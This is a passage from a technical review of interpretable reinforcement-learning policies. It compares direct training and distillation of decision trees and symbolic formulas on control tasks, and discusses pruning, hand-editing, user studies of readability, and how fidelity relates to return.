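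An ordinary policy gradient would raise the average score of the batch, but only the best formula matters. Suppose one version of the network always writes formulas that score 100. Another writes formulas that score 20 in nineteen cases out of twenty and 500 in the other. The second has a lower average, 44, but it finds the formula worth keeping. Landajuela and colleagues therefore use a risk-seeking gradient, which learns only from the top fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch:

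$$\nabla_\theta J_\varepsilon\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\ge R_\varepsilon}(R_i-R_\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is one of the $N$ formulas in the batch, $R_i$ is its score, $R_\varepsilon$ is the lowest score in the top fraction, and $p_\theta(f_i)$ is the probability that the network generates $f_i$.

The search needs many episodes. Testing one batch of 1,000 formulas for ten episodes of 1,000 steps each would take ten million steps. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours formulas that scored well by luck, so the winners need to be retested on new episodes.

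A robot with several motors needs a formula for each. If there are a million candidates per motor, three motors have $10^{18}$ combinations, but searching for one formula at a time means testing at most three million. To search this way, Landajuela and colleagues use a trained network, which they call the anchor, to drive the motors that don't have formulas yet. They search for the first motor's formula while the anchor drives the other two, then fix that formula and search for the second while the anchor drives only the third. They then search for the third formula, which replaces the anchor entirely.

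The whole robot's return determines the choice of each formula, and later formulas can make up for faults in earlier ones. But the first formula has to work alongside the network, as in DiffSES, so this form of direct optimisation still depends on a teacher.

ESPL (efficient symbolic policy learning), which Guo and colleagues published in 2023, trains a layered network on reward instead of testing formulas one by one. The network's units are operations such as multiplication and sine, and the method gradually removes connections until a short formula remains. Because the whole expression is differentiable, ESPL can reuse past experience and needs far fewer episodes.

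### Soft trees and the loss when they become hard

Early results for trees trained on reward were poor. The cart-pole tree that reached only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs was trained with fitted Q-iteration. In the version that Bastani and colleagues tested, a neural network estimates Q-values, and the algorithm fits a new tree after every step instead of adjusting the old one. VIPER solved the task with far less practice, even counting the runs that trained its teacher. A likely reason is that VIPER's labels come from a finished network, while fitted Q-iteration's come from estimates that keep changing. One new label can change every comparison in a tree, as the small cart-pole trees in the second section showed.

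A soft tree, the kind that Coppens and colleagues used for the Mario game, can learn by small steps. At each branching point, the decision goes one way with probability

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot s+b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are adjustable. The output is an average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each. A small change in a weight changes the output slightly, so ordinary policy gradients apply. But a person can't follow a single path through such a tree, so Silva and colleagues, who trained soft trees on reward in 2020, converted them to ordinary trees afterwards. They kept the variable with the largest weight at each branching point and replaced the probability with a threshold.

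Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, print a soft tree for cart-pole whose first branching point is

$$p=\sigma\big(-1.14\,s_1-0.30\,s_2+0.94\,s_3+0.11\,s_4+0.99\big)$$

in this report's numbering of the variables, where $\sigma$ is the function above. The largest weight belongs to the cart's position $s_1$, so the hard version tests only whether $s_1$ is below $0.99/1.14=0.87$ and ignores the pole. It also loses the probabilities. With every variable at zero, $p$ is 0.73, so the soft tree combines both branches in a ratio of about three to one, while the hard tree uses only one of them.

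This conversion brings back the objective mismatch. Training improves the soft tree's return, but the hard tree chooses the actions, and the conversion doesn't use reward. In effect, the soft tree is a teacher that the hard tree copies. Marton and colleagues measured the loss in return on five tasks, including a version of MountainCar with continuous actions. Higher returns are better in every row.

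| Task | Soft tree | After hardening | Nodes after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 14 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | 17 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | 20 |
| MountainCar | −4 | −10 | 3 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | 29 |

On cart-pole, the soft tree achieved a perfect score, but converting it to a hard tree lost three quarters of the return. The hard tree's small size can't explain the loss, since the nine-rule list that Garrido-Merchán distilled earned 210 on the same 500-step task. On MountainCar, the conversion barely lowered the return, but only because the soft tree had not learned to climb out of the valley.

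### Training a hard tree by gradient

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains a tree that is hard from the beginning. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. A neural critic evaluates the tree's decisions during training and isn't used afterwards. Only the tree has to be readable, so the critic can be as complicated as necessary.

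The tree has a fixed depth, and every branching point stores a score and a threshold for each state variable. At each one, the method picks the variable with the highest score, subtracts the threshold from its value, applies $\sigma$ and rounds the result to 0 or 1, so each decision follows one path, as in an ordinary tree. The leaf holds the probabilities of the actions, or the mean of a normal distribution if actions are continuous.

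Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would normally stop training. SYMPOL uses a straight-through gradient, which rounds when the tree acts but ignores the rounding when it calculates the update. Take a tree with one comparison, which pushes right if the angular velocity is above 0.15 and left otherwise. At an angular velocity of 0.10, the calculation gives

$$\sigma(0.10-0.15)=0.49$$

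which rounds to 0, so the tree pushes left. Suppose the critic rates pushing right as better. A slightly lower threshold would leave the rounded value at 0, but it would raise the 0.49, and so the update lowers the threshold. After enough such updates, it falls below 0.10 and the tree pushes right. The scores work in the same way, so another variable can take over a comparison during training.

The hard tree generates every episode, so the rewards reflect its own mistakes. The smooth calculation supplies only the direction of each update. That direction can be wrong because the calculation ignores the sudden jump in behaviour when a threshold crosses a state, but the tree doesn't need to be converted after training.

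The jumps also make training unstable. A change to the first comparison can send most states down different paths, which also changes the states the tree visits. Marton and colleagues collect more steps between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial number, and enlarge the batches at the same rate. Collecting few steps early lets the tree change quickly, and collecting more later reduces the noise. They also use weight decay to keep the variable scores and leaf values small, so the tree can more easily switch to another variable or action. Removing any of these measures lowered the average return.

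With them, a million steps took less than 30 seconds, almost the same as for a network. SYMPOL's trees reached the maximum cart-pole score of 500 within a million steps. Fitted Q-iteration failed on a similar task even though its 200,000 practice runs must have contained more steps than that, so the failure came from the algorithm rather than from a general obstacle to training trees on reward.

Vos and Verwer's decision tree policy optimisation (2024) calculates how a policy gradient would change the action preferences in each visited state, then grows a regression tree to match the changed preferences. This avoids gradients inside the tree. The method resembles PROPEL's cycle of update and projection, but the update starts from the tree itself and needs no neural network to correct the tree.

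### Directly trained and distilled trees of similar size

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees trained to copy a PPO network using a version of DAgger. They trained the network and the SYMPOL tree for a million steps each. The table gives average returns over five training runs with five test episodes each, with the average number of nodes in brackets.

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Network |
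|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 (39) | 446 (62) | 476 (315) | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 (79) | −97 (57) | −75 (173) | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 (55) | −197 (60) | −150 (270) | 241 |
| MountainCar | 94 (23) | 97 (61) | 96 (312) | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 (56) | −1,251 (62) | −854 (388) | −191 |

The distilled trees of depth 5 average 60 nodes, close to SYMPOL's 50. SYMPOL performs far better on LunarLander and pendulum and moderately better on cart-pole. Copying a network and learning from reward work about equally well on Acrobot and MountainCar, where mistakes are easy to recover from. Even with about five times as many nodes, the distilled trees still do worse than SYMPOL on pendulum and LunarLander.

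Using VIPER's weights doesn't change the overall result. On the three tasks with a few discrete actions, VIPER's depth-5 trees earned 457, −77 and −200. These scores are close to those of the distilled trees in the table except on Acrobot, where VIPER did better and slightly beat SYMPOL. Marton and colleagues point out that VIPER's perfect score in the original work came from the easier 200-step cart-pole. They also cite Vos and Verwer, who measured an average of 367 for VIPER on the 500-step version.

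The comparison probably favours SYMPOL somewhat, because Marton and colleagues tuned the settings of SYMPOL and the network over 60 trials each but describe no such tuning for the distillation step. The pendulum baseline looks especially weak. The distilled tree scored over 1,000 points below its teacher, which is not typical of distillation. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, a distilled regression tree scored −394 on a pendulum task where the network scored −133, though the two studies may differ in tree size and in details of the task.

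In the large comparison by Kohler and colleagues, whose students included other policy types and larger trees, distilled students almost always matched the teacher on simple control tasks. When a student already matches the teacher's return, direct training can improve on it only if the teacher is not optimal.

On LunarLander, SYMPOL's tree earns 298 points less than the network even though it was trained directly on reward, so a large gap can remain without any objective mismatch. Either a tree of 55 nodes can't land the spacecraft well, or the training fails to find one that can. Garrido-Merchán's distilled list of about 300 rules earned 155 on this task, so a larger policy trained by imitation may do better than a small one trained on reward.

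Marton and colleagues say SYMPOL has no information loss, but they mean only the loss between the trained policy and the deployed one. They measure it with Cohen's $d$, which divides the drop in average return by the spread between runs, and count values above 0.8 as large. The average $d$ is 3.1 for hardened soft trees, 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5 and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

SYMPOL's average is this close to zero partly because a gain on MountainCar cancels losses elsewhere. On LunarLander, its return fell from −9 in validation to −57 in the final test, even though the tree did not change. That drop can only come from chance and from selecting the runs with the best validation scores. The same effects inflate the other methods' measured conversion loss too.

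Direct training has a clearer advantage when the network trains badly. Marton and colleagues repeated the experiment with advantage actor-critic, an older and less stable algorithm than PPO. With this algorithm, the network earned 0 on MountainCar, so its copies had no useful behavior to imitate, while the SYMPOL tree earned 58. On cart-pole, the network still earned 500, but the return of its depth-8 copies fell from 476 to 223. SYMPOL's return on pendulum also fell, from −323 to −502.

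They also tested five small grid worlds, where most variables record whether a given object is on a given cell. Trees suit such inputs because a single comparison can detect an object. The best possible return is just under 1.

| Grid world | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, random start | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.963 |
| Key and door | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
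| Lava with a gap, small | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Lava with a gap, large | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

SYMPOL does clearly better than the distilled copies in two of the five environments and about as well in the others. In the larger lava world it also beats the network the copies were trained to imitate, so part of its lead over them is due to their weaker teacher.

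Marton and colleagues' tree for DistShift earned a high return without learning the intended task. The agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal, but during training the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The tree learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the tree tested for the goal itself and solved the new layouts. Direct optimisation makes a policy good at earning reward in the training environment, but it doesn't remove any difference between that reward and what the designer wanted.

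### Learning which variable to query

With SYMPOL, the designer fixes the shape of the tree in advance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to learn the shape too. It changes the task so that the agent can't see the state and has to query it, one comparison at a time, before acting. A policy for the changed task is then a decision tree for the original task.

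In cart-pole, the agent would start each decision knowing only the range of every variable. It has the usual two pushes and a set of additional actions, each of which compares one variable with one threshold. One decision might go like this:

1. The agent queries whether the angular velocity is at most −0.15. It is not, so the lower bound on the angular velocity rises to −0.15.
2. The agent queries whether the pole's angle is at most −0.045. It is not, so the lower bound on the angle rises to −0.045.
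3. The agent pushes right. The cart and pole move, and all the bounds return to the full ranges.

These are the comparisons in the first small tree of the second section. To write out the whole tree, a short program starts from the full ranges and looks up the agent's action. If the action is a query, the program creates a branching point and repeats the procedure for both possible answers. If it is a push, the program creates a leaf. The resulting tree describes the policy exactly, even if a large neural network computed the actions during training.

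Each query gives the agent a fixed reward $\zeta$, usually a small penalty, so the agent learns to query only when the answer raises the return by more than the penalty. The penalty applies only to comparisons the agent makes while acting, so a branch it rarely visits can grow large with little effect on the return.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't work well here. It judges an action by its reward plus the estimated value of what comes next, but after every push the agent is back to knowing nothing, so a good push and a disastrous one lead to the same observation. Topin and colleagues add a second Q-function, $Q_o$, which sees the true state $s$ as well as the bounds $o$. Both functions learn from the target

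$$r+\gamma\,Q_o\big(s',o',\arg\max_{a}Q(o',a)\big)$$

where primes mark the next state and bounds. The agent chooses its actions with $Q$, which sees only the bounds, so the result is still a tree.

They applied the idea to three learning algorithms and compared the trees with VIPER's, over 50 trials each. In PrereqWorld, the agent has to make items that require other items. In PotholeWorld, it drives down a three-lane road. One lane is slow but safe, and the other two are faster but have potholes at certain positions. The maximum returns are 200, −4 and 50.

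| Method | Cart-pole | PrereqWorld | Depth | PotholeWorld | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, network teacher | 200.0 | −4.00 | 5.7 | 46.3 | 6.0 |
| VIPER, teacher from exact planning | 200.0 | −4.00 | 6.0 | 46.3 | 9.2 |
| Queries, deep Q-network | 198.7 | −4.08 | 4.3 | 46.9 | 5.4 |
| Queries, PPO | 199.3 | −4.04 | 4.2 | 45.4 | 1.0 |
| Queries, episodic memory | 200.0 | −4.00 | 3.9 | 49.2 | 9.7 |

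The returns are close, but the directly trained trees for PrereqWorld are shallower than VIPER's, and the difference in size grew with the size of the task. A teacher with no limit on its complexity may learn any of several equally good policies, and VIPER's tree then needs enough comparisons to reproduce that policy. Direct training penalises queries, which favours the policy that needs the fewest. In PotholeWorld, PPO found a tree with about one comparison whose return was only 0.9 lower than that of VIPER's tree of depth 6.

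PotholeWorld poses a choice like the one between the bridge and the detour. Dodging every pothole in the fast lanes takes more comparisons than a shallow tree can make, so a shallow tree should stay in the slow lane. When Topin and colleagues limited the tree's depth, the direct method learned to stay there, while VIPER kept imitating a teacher that drives in the fast lanes, and earned less. They designed the task this way, so the result shows that direct training can do better, but not how often it does.

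### Why agents stop querying

Later tests of the method were much less favourable. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, reduced the problem to sorting 16 points into two classes, which a tree of depth 2 can do perfectly. They trained agents with PPO and a related algorithm on seven such problems, five times each. Neither algorithm consistently found the best tree. A common result was a tree with no comparisons, which gives every point the same label.

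To find the cause, they replaced the neural networks with exact tables and calculated the gradient exactly. This version found the best tree every time. Putting back either a neural policy or a neural Q-function made it unreliable again. These results suggest that the formulation is sound but very sensitive to errors.

The exact gradient shows why the agent can give up on queries. Let $\theta(o,a)$ be the policy's score for action $a$ when the bounds are $o$, and $p^\pi(s)$ the discounted distribution over full states, of which the bounds are a part. Then

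$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(o,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s\text{ with bounds }o}p^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid o)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Early in training, the agent hasn't yet learned to use the answer to a query, so querying lowers reward without any benefit, and the query's probability $\pi(a\mid o)$ falls. This probability also multiplies the gradient, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.01 makes learning about the query fifty times slower, even once its answers would be useful. With exact Q-values the agent eventually recovers, but errors in the Q-values can prevent this.

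Kohler and colleagues fix the problem by removing the two probabilities from the update. They average the advantage over all the states that fit the bounds and add the result to the score. They prove that this finds a policy arbitrarily close to the best tree, but only for classification, where the next point is drawn at random from the dataset regardless of how the agent labeled the last one. In control, the agent's actions affect which states it is likely to be in when a query returns a given answer. If a query reveals only that the pole leans right, the lean is probably small under a skilled policy but may be close to a fall under a clumsy one. Changing one leaf therefore changes the value of an action in every other leaf.

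In the follow-up *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) tested control on a two-by-two grid with the goal at the bottom right. One comparison is enough, because the agent can go right if it is in the left column and down otherwise. They tried six algorithms, including versions with a second Q-function like Topin and colleagues' method, and trained each 10,000 times with different rewards for querying. In the range of rewards where the tree with one comparison is best, no algorithm found it at a high rate. The most common result was again a tree without comparisons, which repeats one move and never reaches the goal from half of the cells.

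They then held the reward for querying constant and varied the algorithms' settings. Q-learning found the best tree in only 3% of runs. When given the agent's position, the same algorithm found an optimal policy in 50% of runs. On a classification task of similar size, the algorithms succeeded consistently, so hiding the state is a problem mainly when actions affect what comes next. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard even with full knowledge of the task, so no known method solves all such problems efficiently.

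Another difficulty with policy gradients is that an agent that can't see its position may do better by acting at random. In the grid, choosing between right and down by a coin toss reaches the goal within a few moves without any queries. For some query rewards, this random policy beats every deterministic tree, so maximizing reward favors a policy that isn't a readable rule.

Kohler and colleagues also repeated the cart-pole experiment of Topin and colleagues, using trees of depth at most 2. Imitation did better in their experiment, whereas the original results were almost equal. Topin and colleagues describe limiting the depth by ruling out further queries after a set number in a row, whereas Kohler and colleagues tried several ways of enforcing the limit. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

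For small tasks with known transition probabilities, exact optimisation avoids these learning problems. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) made it about ten times faster than earlier methods by alternating between evaluating a tree and searching for a better one, but it still needs a complete list of states.

Imitation can fail on the four-cell grid too. Once the agent has reached the goal, every action is equally good, so the teacher's choice there is arbitrary. If it chooses "left", its policy uses three actions, but a tree with one comparison can output only two. The copy may then go left in the whole right-hand column and move away from the goal. Kohler and colleagues found that VIPER almost always produced the best tree when the teacher broke ties at random, but less often when it broke them by taking the first action on its list. They still recommend that future work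 use imitation or fixed-shape trees such as SYMPOL's rather than agents that learn to query.

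## Is the resulting policy still readable?

A designer can avoid most of the losses described in the earlier sections by using a larger student. With enough nodes, a tree can copy the network in almost every state, so it hardly matters which mistakes the training loss penalises. But the VIPER tree that plays Pong perfectly has 769 nodes, and the one that controls the half-cheetah has 9,757. Such trees are too large for a person to read, yet a study that reports only return would count them as complete successes.

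How hard these trees are to read depends on the reader's task. At two seconds per comparison, reading the whole half-cheetah tree would take 2.7 hours. Working out a single action would take about 25 seconds, because a path through a balanced tree of this size has only about 12 comparisons. Anyone measuring readability therefore has to choose a task first.

### Measuring readability without people

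Tests with human readers are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for substitutes that a computer can measure. They used the roughly 40,000 policies from their comparison of behavioural cloning with DAgger. The teachers were networks from a public collection, trained on eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The students were linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees (which can also compare combinations of variables) and small neural networks, in 15 combinations of type and size. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes. About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control and only 400 for Atari, so there is much less evidence for the harder tasks.

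Software libraries run each type of model in a different way, which makes their speeds hard to compare. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. One of their linear policies for MountainCar comes to this:

```
y0 =  0.969 * position - 30.830 * velocity + 0.575
y1 = -0.205 * position + 22.592 * velocity - 0.630
y2 = -0.763 * position +  8.237 * velocity + 0.054
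push left if y0 is the largest, right if y2 is, otherwise do nothing
```

They then measured how long the program takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without the rewriting, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements however many parameters they had.

Trees were the most readable type of policy when readability was measured by time. When it was measured by size, a neural network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type gave the best balance of readability and return on every task. A small network was best on LunarLander, and a tree was best on Pong. None of the students solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could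 be.

The ranking by time agrees with three earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models made of equations. But those studies tested classifiers rather than controllers, and Kohler and colleagues ran no new test with people. The ranking by size agrees with Lipton's argument about deep trees and compact networks, which is not an experimental result. This agreement supports using the proxies to rank types of policy roughly, but it doesn't establish that a program that runs twice as fast is twice as easy to follow.

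A processor multiplies about as quickly as it compares, but most people would need to work out 30.830 times 0.02 on paper. Even a reader who does the arithmetic can miss the policy's strategy. If the car above is at position −0.5 and moving right at 0.02, the three scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. Near the bottom of the valley, the policy pushes the car the way it is already going, which is how to rock it out of the valley. Neither proxy measures how easily a reader would notice this strategy.

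### Cutting a large tree down

Ringer and Tokic start from distilled trees with up to 1,024 leaves and compare three ways of pruning them:

1. Depth pruning removes everything below a chosen depth and puts the most common action there.
2. Impurity pruning turns a node into a leaf when nearly all its training examples have the same action.
3. Adaptive pruning runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and keeps the cut only if the return stays high enough.

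After each cut, they merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the tree's behaviour.

The first two strategies ignore reward, so they can easily remove a critical state. Visit counts have the same weakness, because a skilled policy rarely reaches critical states. The adaptive strategy therefore requires each pruned tree to reach a minimum return of

$$R_{\min}=\min\big(\max(R_{\text{last}}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}}-\Delta\big)$$

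where $R_{\text{last}}$ is the return before the cut, $R_{\text{base}}$ the return of the original tree, $\Delta$ the largest drop allowed in one step and $\Phi$ an absolute floor. With an original return of 500, a $\Delta$ of 25 and a floor of 400, the first cut has to keep 475. If it keeps exactly that, the next has to keep only 450, and so on down to 400. A series of small losses can therefore add up to a fifth of the return, and the designer has to decide in advance whether a smaller tree is worth that much.

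Across ten tasks, return usually declined slowly as the tree was pruned and then fell sharply. How much could be pruned before the sharp fall depended on the task. The adaptive strategy did best on most tasks, and on Acrobot some pruned trees scored higher than the original tree. The table shows some of the adaptive strategy's steps on a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, where the network had a return of 262.

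| Leaves | Return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The 32-leaf tree keeps 87% of the large tree's return with 3% of its leaves, though some of that return may be luck. Removing one more leaf lowers the return by 38 points, and that difference has a standard error of about 18 if each figure is an average over 100 episodes.

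On the hardest tasks, even the trees Ringer and Tokic started from lost around half of the network's return, although with up to 1,024 leaves they were already far too large to read. The half-cheetah tree earned 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and the tree for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, earned 1,815 against 3,917.

### Fewer nodes, but harder ones

Another way to shrink a tree is to let each node test a more complex condition. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents INTERPRETER, a distillation method whose trees can compare the difference between two variables with a threshold. INTERPRETER then converts the tree into a short Python program.

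In Pong, the paddle's action depends mostly on whether the ball is above or below it. If the paddle and the ball can each be at eight heights, an ordinary decision tree needs 14 comparisons to get every combination right, because it can only test one height at a time against a threshold. A tree that can test the paddle's height minus the ball's height needs one.

With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the networks they were distilled from on six of eight Atari games, while ordinary trees scored far below the networks, even with many nodes. One printed program for Pong has six if-statements and scores 15.5 out of 21.

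The extra choice makes the search larger, since 172 variables have 14,706 differences. INTERPRETER drops variables that never change, which leaves 54 variables and 1,431 differences in Seaquest. CART then picks whichever difference best separates the teacher's actions, whether or not it means anything. A test on the paddle's height minus the ball's height is easy to understand. But the Seaquest program also contains this one:

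```
Shark_0.y - Submarine_1.prev_x > 1.24
```

The policy subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. A person can calculate the result but will struggle to explain how it relates to playing the game.

The problem is clearest where the teacher was itself a readable rule. The researchers took an expert's schedule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator and distilled it into a short program. The schedule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chose the same amount as the expert every time, but it uses five comparisons, two of which subtract the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on sensible variables, but the original schedule is much clearer, because a reader would not guess the three dates from the program.

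### Correcting a policy by hand

A short program can be worth having even if some of its lines are obscure, because a person can change it. In Seaquest, the game's manual tells players to rescue divers, but the reward comes mainly from shooting enemies. The network therefore learned to shoot and not to bring divers to the surface, and the distilled program copied this. The researchers added one rule at the top:

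```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6% before the edit. The game's reward was wrong, so neither better imitation nor training on that reward would have fixed the fault.

The fault in Pong is harder to spot. One of the program's tests uses the opponent's height, which has a 99.9% correlation with the ball's height because the opponent follows the ball closely. In ordinary games, a student that tests the opponent's height acts almost the same as one that tests the ball's, so measuring fidelity or return there doesn't distinguish them. They act differently in a modified game where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. Replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` kept the score in the ordinary game and prevented the drop in the modified one, without retraining.

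For Tennis, where a single program of up to 64 nodes could not match the network, the researchers distilled a separate 32-node program for each side of the net. A hand-written test chooses between the two, and the combination outscored the single programs.

These edits are good evidence that a readable policy is easy to repair once someone knows what is wrong. They are weaker evidence that people can find the fault by reading the policy, because earlier research had already identified the problems in Seaquest and Pong.

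### Can people predict or correct the policy?

Most tests with people have used trees trained on reward. People read distilled trees the same way, but distilled trees are often larger.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a hardened soft tree, a list of rules and a neural network with drastically simplified weights. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both easier to interpret and use. The study compares times and ratings, but not the number of correct answers. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it.

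Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested how well 231 people could predict the moves of a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without help and then with a description of its policy. The description was a tree, a program, or one of two versions of a text. People with the tree got an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with either text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, and those with little experience of computer science also improved more with that text.

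Ratings can therefore favour a format that helps people less. This weakens the evidence from INTERPRETER's survey, in which 19 machine learning practitioners rated its Pong program above three other kinds of policy. Participants did not have to predict an action or, according to the questionnaire, read the policies carefully.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) asked 50 people to work out which action a distilled tree would take in four states of the game Ms. Pac-Man, but it does not report their overall accuracy. The tree's inputs are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and they have no known meaning in the game. Participants only had to compare numbers, for instance by checking whether 6,893 is below 14,173. Someone who has never seen the game could answer every question correctly without knowing when the character runs from a ghost.

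The participants also appear to have seen a different tree from the one whose return the study reports. The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which match a tree in an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). That version describes the same test with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. The newer tree uses other features, with thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08. The study prints this tree only to depth three but reports the return and fidelity of the full tree.

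Correcting a policy requires more than being able to follow it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a cooking game with a computer teammate, ten in each of five groups. In four groups, the teammate began with a tree trained on reward, which had two or three leaves after pruning. One of those four groups could edit the tree between rounds, up to a depth of four. In the fifth group, the teammate was a neural network.

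The group that edited the tree scored higher than the group that could only look at it in the first kitchen, where cooperation was optional, but not in the second, where the players had to pass each other everything. Seeing the tree without being able to edit it brought no measurable benefit over not seeing it. The neural teammate generally scored highest, although its lead over the editing group was not statistically significant in the first kitchen. It had started with an advantage, because the networks had earned more than the trees in training, at 295 against 171 in the first kitchen and 403 against 315 in the second.

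With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. In the kitchen with optional cooperation, people who knew decision trees well improved more over the rounds. INTERPRETER's developers made the edits to its programs, so those edits don't show what an ordinary user could do.

### What to report about a distilled policy

Papers should report return, fidelity and size for the same policy. On LunarLander, Qian and colleagues copied one network into a tree and into a logistic regression, a linear model that gives each action a probability. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. The regression agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's return. On Ms. Pac-Man, any student could reach perfect fidelity to one of their networks, because that network took the same action in every state.

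Researchers should also report which states they used to measure fidelity, and how many comparisons are in the whole tree and on a typical path. Printing the tree lets readers judge whether its variables make sense, provided it is the same tree whose return was reported.

The whole procedure also needs to be repeated with several networks, distilling each one several times. Running more test episodes with one pruned tree would give a better estimate of its return, but wouldn't show whether a second distillation would produce an equally good tree. Kohler and colleagues repeated each imitation method 50 times on classic control tasks but only five times on Atari games.

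Garrido-Merchán's results for the LunarLander rule lists come close to this standard because they include return, fidelity and size together for copies of five networks.

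## What does the copy show about the original network?

A student describes the original network only where the two agree, and researchers measure agreement on a sample of states. A fault in the student may therefore be absent from the network, and a safety proof for the student doesn't automatically apply to the network. Many methods that raise the student's return also make it a worse description of the network.

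### Replacing a network and understanding it

In the 1990s, researchers who extracted rules from neural-network classifiers judged the rules by four criteria that Andrews and colleagues proposed in 1995: fidelity to the network, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct answer. Consistency is whether repeated training leads to rules that give the same answers, and comprehensibility depends on the number and length of the rules.

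Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. If the network misclassifies an example, rules that repeat the mistake gain fidelity but lose accuracy, and rules that correct it do the opposite. Zhou called this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma and proposed pursuing only accuracy when the rules will replace the network and only fidelity when the goal is to understand it. Rules that outperform the network are unsuitable for understanding it because they can't show how it works. If a network misreads one kind of X-ray and the rules read it correctly, someone inspecting the rules won't find the fault.

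Bewley applies the argument to control, where no list of correct actions exists and performance is measured by return instead of accuracy. A designer who wants to replace the network can discard it once the student performs well. When the goal is to understand the network, Bewley compares the student to a scientific instrument, which nobody would deploy in the network's place.

Garrido-Merchán's KeyDoor rules scored more than twice as high as the half-trained networks they were distilled from. A reader who took the rules as a description of those networks would greatly overestimate the networks' competence.

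The conflict is sharper in control than in classification. If a classifier is right on 95% of examples and the rules agree with it on 90%, the rules must be right on between 85% and 95%. Agreement with a teacher does not limit a policy's return in this way. In the row of positions, the "always left" policy agreed with a perfect teacher on nine moves out of ten and earned nothing. Zhou's dilemma arises only when the network makes mistakes, because fidelity to a perfect classifier is the same as accuracy, but in control, fidelity and return can rank two students in opposite orders even when the teacher is perfect.

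### Fidelity on which states?

Bewley's three measures of fidelity (on the network's states, the student's states or chosen states) can be far apart. Suppose a tree copies a cart-pole network perfectly, except that it pushes the wrong way whenever the pole leans more than eight degrees. The frequencies in the table are invented but plausible:

| States compared | Share with a lean above 8° | Fidelity |
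|---|---|---|
| States the network visits | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| States the tree visits | 5% | 95% |
| Only states with a lean above 8° | 100% | 0% |

The first figure is relevant to how the network behaves in ordinary operation, and the last to how it would react if a gust of wind tipped the pole. Fidelity on the tree's own states matters mostly when the tree will replace the network, since many of those states may never come up while the network is in control. DAgger trains on the states the tree visits, so a small tree fitted with it may use some of its comparisons to describe how the network would recover from mistakes the network doesn't make.

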